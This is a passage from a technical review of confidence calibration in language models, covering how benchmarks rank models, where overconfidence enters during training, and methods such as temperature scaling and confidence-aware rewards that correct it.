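The study probably understates the effect of wording, because it excludes cases where a new instruction changed the answer. It also doesn't show the effect of rewording the question itself. AA-Symmetry, a newer test from Artificial Analysis, rewords answer options and negates questions, but it measures whether a model's decision stays the same, not whether its confidence does.

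### Why the tests rank models differently

Three models appear in both LifeEval and ConfidenceBench.

| Model | ECE on LifeEval | ECE on ConfidenceBench | Brier score on ConfidenceBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.025 | 0.198 | 0.213 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.063 | 0.169 | 0.251 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.098 | 0.188 | 0.227 |

Of the three models, Gemini 2.5 Pro has the best ECE on LifeEval and the worst on ConfidenceBench, so which model is better calibrated can depend on the test. Its good result on LifeEval may be partly due to the life tables. On ConfidenceBench, it has the best Brier score despite its poor ECE, because it is the most accurate.

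Question format explains some of the disagreement between test results. A model can be well calibrated on four-option multiple-choice questions it can't answer simply by reporting 25% confidence when it guesses. The same model may still be overconfident when it has to produce an answer itself, or may answer questions it should decline on AA-Omniscience, which doesn't ask for a confidence level.

Difficulty also matters, and it varies by model. The logic puzzles were easy for o3 and very hard for GPT-4o, so the difference in the models' overconfidence on that set partly reflects a difference in logical ability. A fairer comparison would use questions on which the two models are equally accurate.

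The tests also treat doubt differently. Michael and colleagues dropped 54 replies in which models answered "maybe" or "I'm not sure". ConfidenceBench counts a refusal as a guess with 25% confidence, while AA-Omniscience rewards it. A model that often declines to answer could therefore have some of its most cautious replies excluded from the first test, get an average score for them on the second and rank first on the third.

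Across the tests, models that reason before answering were usually better calibrated, and so were larger models within the same family. Newer models weren't always better, since Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did much worse than the older Gemini 2.5 models. In both LifeEval and Xia and colleagues' experiments, confidence fell too little on hard questions, though the evidence for this is strongest for older chat models. Not every recent model is overconfident, as Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories of ConfidenceBench.

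### Released products and base models

All the models in these tests are post-trained, so their stated confidence depends on the base model, the post-training, the instructions in the prompt and how long they reason. The tests measure the combined result, which is what users need, but they can't show how well calibrated the base model was.

DeepSeek built DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 from the same base model, but on LifeEval V3 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.124 and R1 had an ECE of 0.031. The difference could come from R1's extra training, its longer reasoning or its use of the life tables. Neither figure measures the base model's own calibration.

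Testing the base model in the same way would not settle the matter. A base model continues text, so when asked for its confidence it may produce a typical-looking number or another question. Nothing in particular would lead it to decline, either. Token probabilities allow a fairer comparison, but only if researchers can get them for both versions of a model and correct for the base model's tendency not to begin its reply with an answer letter. Developers of the leading commercial models rarely release the base versions, so this comparison is mostly limited to open models.

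## Finding where overconfidence enters

Tests of a released model measure the combined effect of every step in its training. To find out which step made it overconfident, researchers can test checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved at different points in training. They have to use the same questions, prompts and scoring for each checkpoint.

The results in this table are made up. The questions ask for the birth years of obscure real people and of invented people, such as the physicist Niels Torv. Any confidence in a birth year for an invented person is overconfidence.

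| Version of the model | Real people: confidence / accuracy | Invented people: confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0% / 0% | 0% |
| Partway through pretraining | 3% / 2% | 3% |
| Finished base model | 12% / 11% | 6% |
| After fine-tuning on example replies | 31% / 12% | 25% |
| After reinforcement learning | 63% / 12% | 58% |

Most of the overconfidence appears in the last two steps, where confidence about real people rises by 51 points and accuracy by only one. But the base model is already slightly overconfident about invented people.

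This comparison shows when the problem arose but not why, because each step changes the data, the training objective and often the prompt format. To find the cause, researchers have to return to the checkpoint before overconfidence rose and repeat the step with only one thing changed.

### Why pretraining favors calibration

Cross-entropy loss is lowest when a model's probabilities match real frequencies, so minimizing it pushes a base model toward calibration. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) prove that a model is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions exactly when no correction based only on its confidence, such as lowering every 70% to 60%, would reduce its loss on them. They then assume that pretraining finds any improvement that is easy to learn. Related theorems partly support this assumption but don't prove it for real language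 models.

The argument applies only to text like the training text. If 70% of the Danish physicists in that text studied in Copenhagen, a calibrated model gives Copenhagen a 70% probability for an obscure Danish physicist it knows nothing else about. It may also give 70% for Torv, who is invented, and so be overconfident by 70 points. Training does little to correct this, because nearly all the physicists in the training text are real.

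Rare subjects also have little influence on training. If a group of questions makes up a millionth of the text, correcting a model's confidence on them from 70% to an accurate 60% would lower the average loss by only about 0.00000002. Nakkiran and colleagues exclude TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, because it doesn't match the training distribution. They would not be surprised if a base model were miscalibrated on it.

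### Calibration over meanings

Cross-entropy loss is computed over tokens, but users care about what an answer means. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore group sampled answers by meaning, as is done for semantic entropy. They define the model's confidence as the share of answers in the largest group, and count the model as right if that group's answer is correct.

Their theory predicts that a base model will be calibrated in this sense if it can accurately estimate, before writing anything, how likely it is to give each possible answer. It doesn't need to be able to identify the correct answer.

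Suppose a model names Kigali as Rwanda's capital in 70% of its answers and Nairobi in 30%, and training should lower the 70% to 60%. The probability of opening with "Kigali" then has to fall by a seventh, and the probability of opening with "Nairobi" has to rise by a third. If answers that open with "The capital is" go on to name Kigali 70% of the time, the probability of that opening should stay the same, and the correction has to come at a later token. The model can make these changes only if it can estimate how often each opening leads to each answer.

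The theory gives no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning. Suppose a model earns 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and its best answer has a 60% chance of being right. If it gives that answer with probability q, its expected reward is

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q)

when the only alternative has the other 40%. This is highest when q is 1, so the model earns most by always giving the same answer. Its samples then agree 100% of the time, but it is right only 60% of the time.

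Step-by-step reasoning can also break calibration, because the model often doesn't know its final answer until it has worked through the problem.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in more than 650 combinations of model, answer style and question set. The models had 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and the questions came from two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Each prompt contained five worked examples, and the researchers sampled 50 answers per question.

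Nearly all the base models, including those with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in one word or a full sentence. Since SimpleQA consists of hard questions, obscure facts don't necessarily make a base model overconfident. The study did not include questions about invented people.

Many post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually overconfident. Base models that reasoned step by step were also poorly calibrated on mathematics, but they were underconfident. This method measures confidence by the share of a model's samples that agree on an answer, so if 60% of the samples agree on the right answer to every problem, the model's accuracy is 100% and its confidence is 60%. The result is compatible with LifeEval, where reasoning models stated their confidence after they finished reasoning and were well calibrated.

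In a more direct test of the proposed mechanism, the researchers trained small add-ons to Qwen2.5 base models to predict the distribution of the model's answers from the question alone. The models whose answers were easiest to predict were the best calibrated. This fits the theory, but the comparison mixed answer styles, so step-by-step reasoning could have made answers harder to predict and worsened calibration for separate reasons.

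### Pythia from the first steps of training

In an older study, *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) followed calibration during pretraining. They tested all eight base models in the Pythia family, which have 70 million to 12 billion parameters and were trained on the same text in the same order. They also tested a series of checkpoints from the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

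Models of every size had an ECE below 0.1 when predicting the next token of ordinary text. The 1.4-billion-parameter model reached a low ECE early in training and stayed there while its accuracy kept improving, so a model can be well calibrated long before its accuracy peaks.

The models took longer to become calibrated on facts. Zhu and colleagues had them predict the first token of names and other entities in Wikipedia text. Checkpoints from before step 1,000, out of 143,000, were almost always wrong at every level of confidence. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to weights that were still close to random. However, an untrained transformer usually gives every token a very low probability, so any confident errors at this stage probably came from the first few hundred training steps.

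On MMLU, accuracy stayed close to chance at every size, but calibration error fell as the models got larger. The larger models gave lower confidence to answers they couldn't work out. Calibration error also fell during training, apart from a small rise at the last checkpoint. Nakkiran and colleagues found no link between calibration and model size when they grouped answers by meaning, so the link on MMLU may depend on the multiple-choice format.

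### Which part of post-training does the damage

OpenAI's 2023 plots for GPT-4 show that calibration got worse during post-training, but they don't show which stage was responsible. Studies of open models can separate the effects of supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example replies, from those of later training on preferences or rewards. Direct preference optimization (DPO), one method of preference training, uses pairs of replies to make the better reply more likely relative to the worse one.

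| Study | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training or reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | LLaMA 7B | Worse calibration | Little further change |
| He and colleagues | Llama 7B | Higher confidence | Still higher confidence |
| He and colleagues | Mistral 7B | Calibration preserved | Much higher confidence |
| Nakkiran and colleagues | Mistral 7B | Fairly good calibration | Much worse calibration |

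The two Mistral results agree, but both studies used models from the Zephyr project, so they are not independent evidence.

Supervised fine-tuning uses cross-entropy loss, so it doesn't have to damage calibration. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, the damage depended on the data and the amount of training. Calibration usually got worse with each of three passes over a small set of examples. Training on replies generated by a GPT model did more harm than training on volunteers' replies, which were more varied. Training only a small set of added weights, a method called LoRA, prevented most of the decline.

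The reinforcement learning result is weaker evidence because the experiment started from a model whose calibration had already worsened and used LoRA, which limits how much a model can change. Reinforcement learning might still harm calibration in a well-calibrated model or with full training.

Newer models show the same overall decline. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six pairs of base and post-trained models on MMLU. To separate the effect of post-training from that of the chat format, they gave each post-trained model both the base model's prompt and a chat prompt. The table shows ECE, calculated over all four answer options.

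| Model | Base | Post-trained, same prompt | Post-trained, chat prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

ECE rose by an average of 0.158 between the first and last columns, even though accuracy improved slightly. About five sixths of the increase came with the new weights rather than the chat format.

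The base models' stated confidence was already poorly calibrated. When asked for a percentage, they had an average ECE of 0.39, compared with 0.61 for the post-trained models in chat format. A model can therefore have well-calibrated token probabilities but be unable to state a well-calibrated percentage.

### Confidence in a model's own answers

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested whether a post-trained model is more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as the model's own. They placed the same answer either in the model's turn or, as a control, in the user's turn, then asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct.

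Average confidence was higher for answers in the model's turn, by 16 points with P(True), 18 with a stated percentage and 27 with phrases such as "somewhat high". GPT-5.2 showed the same tendency, with differences of 8, 11 and 22 points.

In the main experiment, they placed all four options for each question in the model's turn, one at a time. At least three of the four were wrong, and the model would not have chosen most of them. So the result applies to answers presented as the model's own, including ones it would not have given. The prompts also differed slightly in wording, such as "your answer" versus "the answer", so the position of the answer was not the only difference. The effect also appeared on open-ended questions.

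Presenting an answer as the model's own explains only part of the overconfidence. Only one of the four options can be correct, so a model's confidences in them should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, they totaled 198% to 315% when the answers appeared as the model's own, and 135% to 243% when they appeared as the user's.

The same effect may have contributed to Claude Sonnet 4's 96% confidence in the answers that Michael and colleagues attributed to it.

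### When training continues too long

Overconfidence can also grow within a single stage of training. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* followed a ResNet-50 image classifier as it trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. Of three checkpoints examined closely, epoch 40 had the highest ECE and epoch 60 the lowest. By epoch 200, the model was more accurate, but its ECE had risen again. It was now nearly as confident on images it had been unsure about at epoch 60 as on the rest.

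The same thing happened when the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on multiple-choice science questions with LoRA. Calibration was best early in training. After that, accuracy improved only slightly while ECE rose considerably. At the end of ordinary fine-tuning on ARC-Challenge, the model answered 81.3% of questions correctly and had an ECE of 17.2 percentage points. If all of that error was overconfidence, the model's average confidence was about 98.5%.

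The problem was worse on a different set of questions. After fine-tuning on the easier ARC-Easy questions, the model had an accuracy of 92.8% and an ECE of 6.5 points on that dataset. On CommonsenseQA, its accuracy was 72.1% and its ECE was 25.4 points. Its accuracy was about 21 points lower on CommonsenseQA, but on the same assumption, its confidence fell by only two points, from 99% to 97%.

Nakkiran and colleagues explain why pretraining usually avoids overconfidence. Language model developers monitor the loss on text that the model hasn't trained on and stop before it rises. Developers of image classifiers often keep training as long as accuracy improves, even if the loss on new images is rising. When the loss rises but accuracy doesn't fall, the model has usually become more confident in its remaining mistakes.

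These results weaken Cheon and Paik's suggestion, from their work on noise pretraining, that random initial weights are the main cause of overconfidence in finished classifiers. The same network, trained from the same initial weights, was much better calibrated at epoch 60 than at epoch 200. Initialization could still affect how quickly a network becomes overconfident later. It could also contribute to the high ECE at epoch 40, although ECE alone doesn't show whether the network was overconfident or underconfident then.

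The researchers also trained models to stay close to an earlier checkpoint's predictions and to targets based on that checkpoint's internal features. On ARC-Challenge, this lowered Llama 3 8B's expected calibration error to 3.6 points with an early checkpoint and to 9.7 with a late one. The early checkpoint therefore contained useful information about uncertainty that the late one had partly lost.

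### A default answer for unfamiliar questions

Fine-tuning also teaches a model what to do when it doesn't know an answer. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that a model learns a "blind guess" from the fine-tuning examples that it cannot answer from its existing knowledge. Formally, this is the single distribution of replies P that gives the lowest total loss L over those examples:

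P_unf = argmin_P Σᵢ L(P, sᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the target reply or the reward for example i. Because P doesn't depend on the question, the model can fall back on it whenever a question is unfamiliar.

In one test of this, they fine-tuned two versions of Llama 2 7B on MMLU questions. For familiar questions, the correct letters were spread evenly over A, B, C and D in both versions' training data. For unfamiliar questions, the target letters were spread evenly for the first version but half B and half C for the second. On new questions, both versions favored the right letter when the subject was familiar. As questions became less familiar, the first version moved toward a probability of 25% for each letter, and the second toward 50% each for B and C.

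The labels on examples a model couldn't answer could directly produce overconfidence. If they lead the model to give B and C 50% each when it has no information about the answer, it will be right 25% of the time on a four-option test where each letter is correct equally often. The labels alone would then make it overconfident by 25 points.

The second experiment used trivia questions that require a written answer. When the target for every question was the correct answer, the model gave more wrong answers as questions became less familiar. When the target for unfamiliar questions was "I don't know", it gave that reply more often as questions became less familiar. A third version had the same number of "I don't know" targets, but on randomly chosen questions, and how often it abstained didn't depend on familiarity. Frequent "I don't know" targets are therefore not enough, and they have to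 be on the questions the model can't answer.

Rewards had a similar effect. In reinforcement learning, Kang and colleagues gave +2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. If an abstention also cost 3 points, the models guessed on unfamiliar questions, and if it cost nothing, they abstained. A blind guess among four options has an expected reward of

0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75

which is better than −3 but worse than 0. With the second set of rewards, answering pays only if the chance of being right is above 60%.

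Reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning, can have the same problem. Kang and colleagues trained some to judge whether answers were correct, but the unfamiliar questions in the training data came only with correct answers. As new questions became less familiar, these models increasingly judged wrong answers to be correct. Reinforcement learning with such a model could therefore reward confident, made-up answers about obscure subjects.

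The experiments are good evidence of cause and effect, because only the treatment of the unfamiliar examples changed. But they used one 7B model and test questions similar to the fine-tuning questions. They don't show how much of the overconfidence in current products comes from this source.

### What happens inside on unknown names

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes part of how Claude 3.5 Haiku responds when a user asks about a person. Anthropic's researchers identified features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognizable concepts. One group of "can't answer" features is active by default and leads the model to decline. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, the basketball player, activates "known answer" features that suppress this default, but an unknown name, "Michael Batkin", doesn't, so the model says it lacks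 the information.

The researchers changed the outcome by activating the "known answer" features for Michael Batkin, which made the model say fairly consistently that he plays chess.

The mechanism can also fail without intervention, when the model recognizes a name but knows little else about the person. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that other people wrote. Some of the "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

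If this mechanism is common, partly familiar names may be more likely than invented ones to produce false answers. The invented name "Niels Torv" might leave the default in place, while the name of a real physicist who appears in many lists but few biographies might switch it off. Researchers could test this by comparing invented names, obscure names, and names that a model recognizes without being able to describe the person.

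The model seems to have learned to decline by default during post-training. Without the chat format, it completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". Post-training can therefore reduce guessing even if it makes a model more confident in the answers it does give.

This evidence comes from a few prompts and one older model. Anthropic notes that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, and the interventions often had to be much stronger than the normal activity. The features also concern whether the model answers at all, and the study didn't measure the probability it assigns to an answer.

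### Do tests reward guessing?

Kalai and colleagues offer a broader, two-part explanation. In pretraining, some errors are unavoidable even if every statement in the training text is true, because the text doesn't repeat most facts often enough for a model to learn them. Later, tests that count only right answers reward guessing.

Kalai and colleagues build on a classic statistical estimate. The share of examples in a sample that occur exactly once is roughly the chance that the next example will be new. If 200 of 1,000 statements about birthdays occur only once, about 20% of further statements from the same source will be new. A model trained on those 1,000 statements can't know the new facts unless it can infer them.

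This explains why a model makes errors, but not why it is overconfident. A model that doesn't know someone's birthday and assigns each day a probability of 1/365 is calibrated, even though its guess will almost always be wrong.

The second part concerns the choice between answering and abstaining. If a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs k points, then an answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − k(1 − p). Answering pays when

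p > k / (1 + k)

If wrong answers carry no penalty, a model with any chance of being right gets a higher expected score by answering than by abstaining. With a penalty of 1 point, as in AA-Omniscience's net score, answering is better only when the chance of being right is above 50%, and with a penalty of 9 points the threshold rises to 90%.

Many popular tests don't penalize wrong answers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including MMLU-Pro, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam (in its accuracy score).

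The incentive to guess is weaker on open-ended questions. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that a random guess always has some chance of success on a multiple-choice test, but that a free-form answer needs some information to do better than abstaining. A made-up birth year for Torv earns 0 points, the same as "I don't know". Since there is no penalty for guessing, a model that has learned to guess on other questions may do so here too.

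A test score also has to influence training before it can affect a model. Developers may use scores to choose between versions of a model, which is an indirect influence. The influence is more direct if they use test-like questions in reinforcement learning and reward only right answers.

Guessing also differs from overconfidence, since a model could state 5% confidence in its guesses without losing points on an accuracy test. The incentive argument therefore explains high hallucination rates better than it explains poor calibration. Reinforcement learning may connect guessing to overconfidence if it makes a model give the same guess every time, which raises confidence as measured by token probability or agreement among samples.

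*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and incentives as causes but don't separate them experimentally. Kang and colleagues did separate them on a small scale by changing only the reward for abstaining. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that, in several models, moderate rewards for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. These results show that incentives can change how often models guess, but not that leaderboards caused the guessing in any particular product.

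### Which explanations compete

Most of these explanations can be true together, because they concern different steps. Pretraining can teach a model that the answer to a question about when a physicist was born is a year. Fine-tuning can teach it to give a specific year by default when the physicist is obscure, and rewards for right answers can concentrate the probability on one year. The "known answer" features may then be how the model carries out a policy it learned from such examples, rather than a separate cause.

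Researchers disagree about whether trained image classifiers are overconfident mainly because of their initial weights or because training continues too long. Calibration improves and then declines during training, which favors the second explanation, though noise pretraining shows that initial weights can matter when data are limited.

The other question is whether supervised fine-tuning or later preference training does more damage to calibration. The answer probably depends on the training recipe. Supervised fine-tuning can harm it when the model makes several passes over a small, repetitive dataset, but the Mistral models were still fairly well calibrated until DPO.

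For questions like those on ordinary exams, the evidence suggests that overconfidence enters mainly during post-training, because base models of several families are well calibrated and their post-trained versions are not. The source of overconfidence about invented people is less clear. A base model can be calibrated on real physicists and still be overconfident about an invented person such as Torv, and none of these studies followed confidence in invented names through every stage of one model's training.

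## Correcting confidence and checking it on unfamiliar questions

Developers can correct a model's overconfidence by adjusting its probabilities after training or by training it to state its confidence more accurately. Either way, they fit the correction on one set of questions, and it may fail on others.

### Temperature scaling

The simplest correction, temperature scaling, divides every logit by the same number T before applying softmax:

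pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

A temperature above 1 brings the probabilities closer together, which lowers confidence without changing which answer ranks first. Researchers choose the temperature that gives the lowest cross-entropy loss on questions with known answers. *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022) notes that temperature scaling works surprisingly well for a method with a single parameter.

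Suppose a model answers four-option questions, and the logit of its chosen option is 5 higher than each of the other three on familiar questions and 4 higher on unknown ones.

| Temperature | Familiar: confidence / accuracy | Unknown: confidence / accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no correction) | 98% / 80% | 95% / 25% |
| 2 (fitted on familiar questions) | 80% / 80% | 71% / 25% |
| 3.45 (fitted on equal numbers of both) | 59% / 80% | 52% / 25% |

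A temperature of 2 calibrates the model on familiar questions but leaves it overconfident by 46 points on unknown ones. Fitting a single temperature to both kinds makes the model underconfident on familiar questions and still overconfident on unknown ones. The model's logits are almost as far apart on unknown questions as on familiar ones, so dividing them all by the same temperature can't calibrate both.

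### Early evidence on new datasets

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) compared many ways of estimating uncertainty on classification problems whose test data differed from the training data. According to *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*, the comparison showed that models were much less calibrated on the shifted data.

Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, tested temperature scaling on two early language models, BERT and RoBERTa. They fine-tuned each model on one dataset per task, fitted the temperature on held-out examples from that dataset, and tested it on a second dataset for the same task. The table shows BERT's expected calibration error (ECE) in percentage points, before and after scaling.

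| Task | Same dataset | New dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 2.54 → 1.14 | 7.03 → 3.61 |
| Whether two sentences mean the same | 2.71 → 0.97 | 8.51 → 7.15 |
| Choosing the most plausible continuation | 2.49 → 0.85 | 12.62 → 12.83 |

The correction carried over best to the first task's new dataset, where BERT was still 74% accurate. It failed on the last one, HellaSWAG, whose questions are designed to fool such models. BERT's accuracy there was 34%, compared with 79% on the original dataset. The best temperature for HellaSWAG was 3.61 and the best for the original dataset was 0.99, but finding the higher value requires labeled answers from HellaSWAG. (A temperature of 0.99 barely changes any probability, so it is unclear why the error on the original dataset fell so much.)

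Desai and Durrett had more success on new datasets with label smoothing, which trains a model to give the right answer a probability of 90% instead of 100%. RoBERTa's expected calibration error fell from 11.93 to 2.14 points on HellaSWAG, but rose from 1.76 to 8.81 on the original dataset. Label smoothing probably helped by lowering the model's confidence on all questions, not by making it recognize unfamiliar ones.

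### Borrowing the base model's confidence

Base models are often better calibrated than their post-trained versions, so developers can use a base model as a guide. One way is to keep a model close to an earlier checkpoint during fine-tuning. Another, from Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, adjusts the finished model and doesn't require any labeled answers:

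1. Collect questions from the new task.
2. Record the probabilities that the base model and the post-trained model give to each option.
3. Discard the questions on which the two models choose different options.
4. On the rest, choose the temperature that brings the post-trained model's probabilities closest to the base model's.

The last step minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ:

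T* = argmin_T Σₓ Σᵢ pᵢ(x) ln [pᵢ(x) / qᵢ(x, T)]

Here x is a question, p is the base model's distribution over the options, and q is the post-trained model's distribution at temperature T.

The third step matters because the base model's confidence is in its own answer, which may differ from the post-trained model's. Suppose the base model gives B 50% and C 20%, but the post-trained model chooses C. Post-training usually improves accuracy, so 20% is probably too low for C. Raising the temperature also can't lower the probability of the top answer of four below 25%. If the post-trained model's other three logits are equal, the closest match is 25% for every option, which requires an infinite temperature. Including many such questions makes the fitted temperature too high and the model underconfident.

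The method reduced the post-trained Gemma 3 12B's average ECE across MMLU's 57 subjects from 23.7% to 8.6%. Ordinary temperature scaling with a small number of labeled questions reduced it to 9.7%. The base model can come from a different company than the post-trained model. Luo and colleagues used the base version of Gemma 3 12B to lower GPT-4o's ECE on medical exam questions from 21.2% to 7.0%.

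These results show that developers can refit the temperature for a new subject without an answer key, which helps when labels are scarce. Each MMLU subject had its own fitted temperature, so the results don't show that one temperature works across subjects.

The corrected confidence can't be better calibrated than the base model's, though. If the base model is overconfident about invented people, such as the physicist Niels Torv, a post-trained model that matches it will be too.

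### Rewarding accurate confidence

Reinforcement learning usually rewards only correct answers, so the confidence a model states has no effect on its reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a penalty based on the Brier score:

reward = y − (c − y)²

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

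p − [(c − p)² + p(1 − p)] = p² − (c − p)²

The average reward is highest when the model's stated confidence, c, equals the probability that its answer is right, p. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% confidence gives an average reward of 0.36, while stating 100% gives 0.20. The highest possible average reward is p², so the model also gets more reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

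Some other penalties would reward deliberate mistakes. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being right scores at best 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while an answer that is certain to be wrong scores 0 if stated with 0% confidence.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from several passages. To create uncertainty, they removed some of the passages needed for the answer. They then tested the model on six other datasets covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

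| Version | ECE on the training task | Average ECE on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, plus a separate confidence classifier | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Reward for correctness and confidence | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The combined reward worked best on both the training task and the other datasets, with almost no loss of accuracy on the training task. But its calibration error was seven times as high on the other datasets, and Damani and colleagues acknowledge that this error is often still high outside the training domain. The trained model could also give high confidence to several contradictory answers.

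### Confidence before and after reasoning

In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained models to state their confidence twice, once before reasoning and once after answering. The target for the first is the share of the model's attempts at the question that succeed, and the target for the second is whether the answer it gave is right. These are the capability and response targets that Yang, Wu and colleagues distinguished.

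They trained a 7B and a 30B model on mathematics problems with numerical answers, then tested the second confidence on GPQA (graduate-level science), TriviaQA and SimpleQA. The table gives ECE after training with a reward for correctness only, with the reward from Damani and colleagues, and with CALIBER.

| Questions | 7B model | 30B model |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.211 / 0.092 / 0.028 | 0.162 / 0.029 / 0.022 |
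| GPQA | 0.609 / 0.149 / 0.093 | 0.400 / 0.130 / 0.025 |
| TriviaQA | 0.317 / 0.161 / 0.082 | 0.418 / 0.144 / 0.111 |
| SimpleQA | 0.789 / 0.546 / 0.296 | 0.942 / 0.437 / 0.399 |

SimpleQA is the largest distribution shift. The models answered only about 5% of its questions correctly, so the 7B model's ECE of 0.296 suggests that its confidence averaged about 35%. For the 30B model, a method that used a single confidence and a target halfway between CALIBER's two targets had an ECE of 0.374, slightly better than CALIBER's.

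Matching each confidence to its target seems to matter most on unfamiliar questions. When Finlay and colleagues swapped the two targets, the 7B model's ECE hardly changed on mathematics but rose from 0.296 to 0.529 on SimpleQA.

If the 7B model had given its accuracy on each dataset as its confidence in every answer, it would have had a better Brier score than CALIBER on SimpleQA and GPQA, but not on TriviaQA. On SimpleQA, where its accuracy was 5%, this constant confidence would have scored 0.048, far better than CALIBER's 0.163. The difference on GPQA was small, 0.236 compared with 0.246. But nobody knows the accuracy on new questions in advance. A constant 78%, the model's accuracy on mathematics, would have scored 0.58 on SimpleQA, so CALIBER was a big improvement on what was available beforehand.

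### Transfer to new subjects and new tasks

Developers can also fine-tune a model on examples of well-calibrated confidence. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) had GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 70B answer each training question several times and measured how often the answers agreed. They converted each level of agreement into the accuracy observed at that level, then trained each model to state that accuracy as its confidence. When GPT-4.1 mini learned to state the raw agreement instead, its ECE on MMLU-Pro was 0.31 rather than 0.05, because agreement overstates accuracy.

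Training on exam questions, school mathematics and trivia together reduced GPT-4.1 mini's ECE from at least 0.42 to between 0.04 and 0.08 on new questions from those datasets. The effect on other subjects was smaller.

| New questions | Before training | After confidence training | After training on both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Medicine | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
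| Law | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

The other task was to choose which of two questions the model was more likely to answer correctly. Training on one task alone didn't reliably improve the other, although both seem to require the same knowledge. On new subjects, the model's stated confidence was better after training on both tasks than after confidence training alone. However, training on both made Llama slightly worse at choosing between questions.

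Xi and colleagues took Qwen3-14B's replies to TriviaQA questions, replaced the confidence stated in each with the score from their probe of the model's activations, and fine-tuned the base version of the model on the edited replies. On other datasets, this lowered the ECE of stated confidence from 0.542 to 0.113. But those datasets also consist of short factual questions, so they are a milder test than a move from mathematics to obscure facts would be.

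### What models learn when they predict their own accuracy

*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* by Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) is the most detailed study of what such training teaches. They trained ten open models, most with 3 to 9 billion parameters, to predict their own accuracy. As with P(IK), each model received the question and made its prediction before answering. The multiple-choice questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the models answered without reasoning first.

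For each question, Yax and colleagues defined accuracy as the probability that the model gave to the right option. They also measured consistency, which is how strongly the model favored one option, right or wrong:

consistency = 1 − H / ln M

Here H is the entropy of the model's probabilities and M is the number of options. Three made-up examples, in which A is the right answer, show how the two can differ.

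| Probabilities of A, B, C and D | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 97% | 0.88 |
| 1%, 97%, 1%, 1% | 1% | 0.88 |
| 25% each | 25% | 0 |

The test questions covered whole subjects left out of training, including history, philosophy and ophthalmology. Easy multiplication was also left out, but training included easy addition and harder multiplication, so the arithmetic test questions were still similar to the training ones.

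The models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with accuracy on the held-out subjects before training (0.04), but the correlation averaged 0.73 after training. Some of the gain may come from the trained models giving their predictions through an added output instead of as text.

On held-out medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). It predicted high accuracy on many questions for which it consistently chose a wrong option, and it never predicted an accuracy below 25%, though its real accuracy was often close to zero. On held-out arithmetic, its predictions correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

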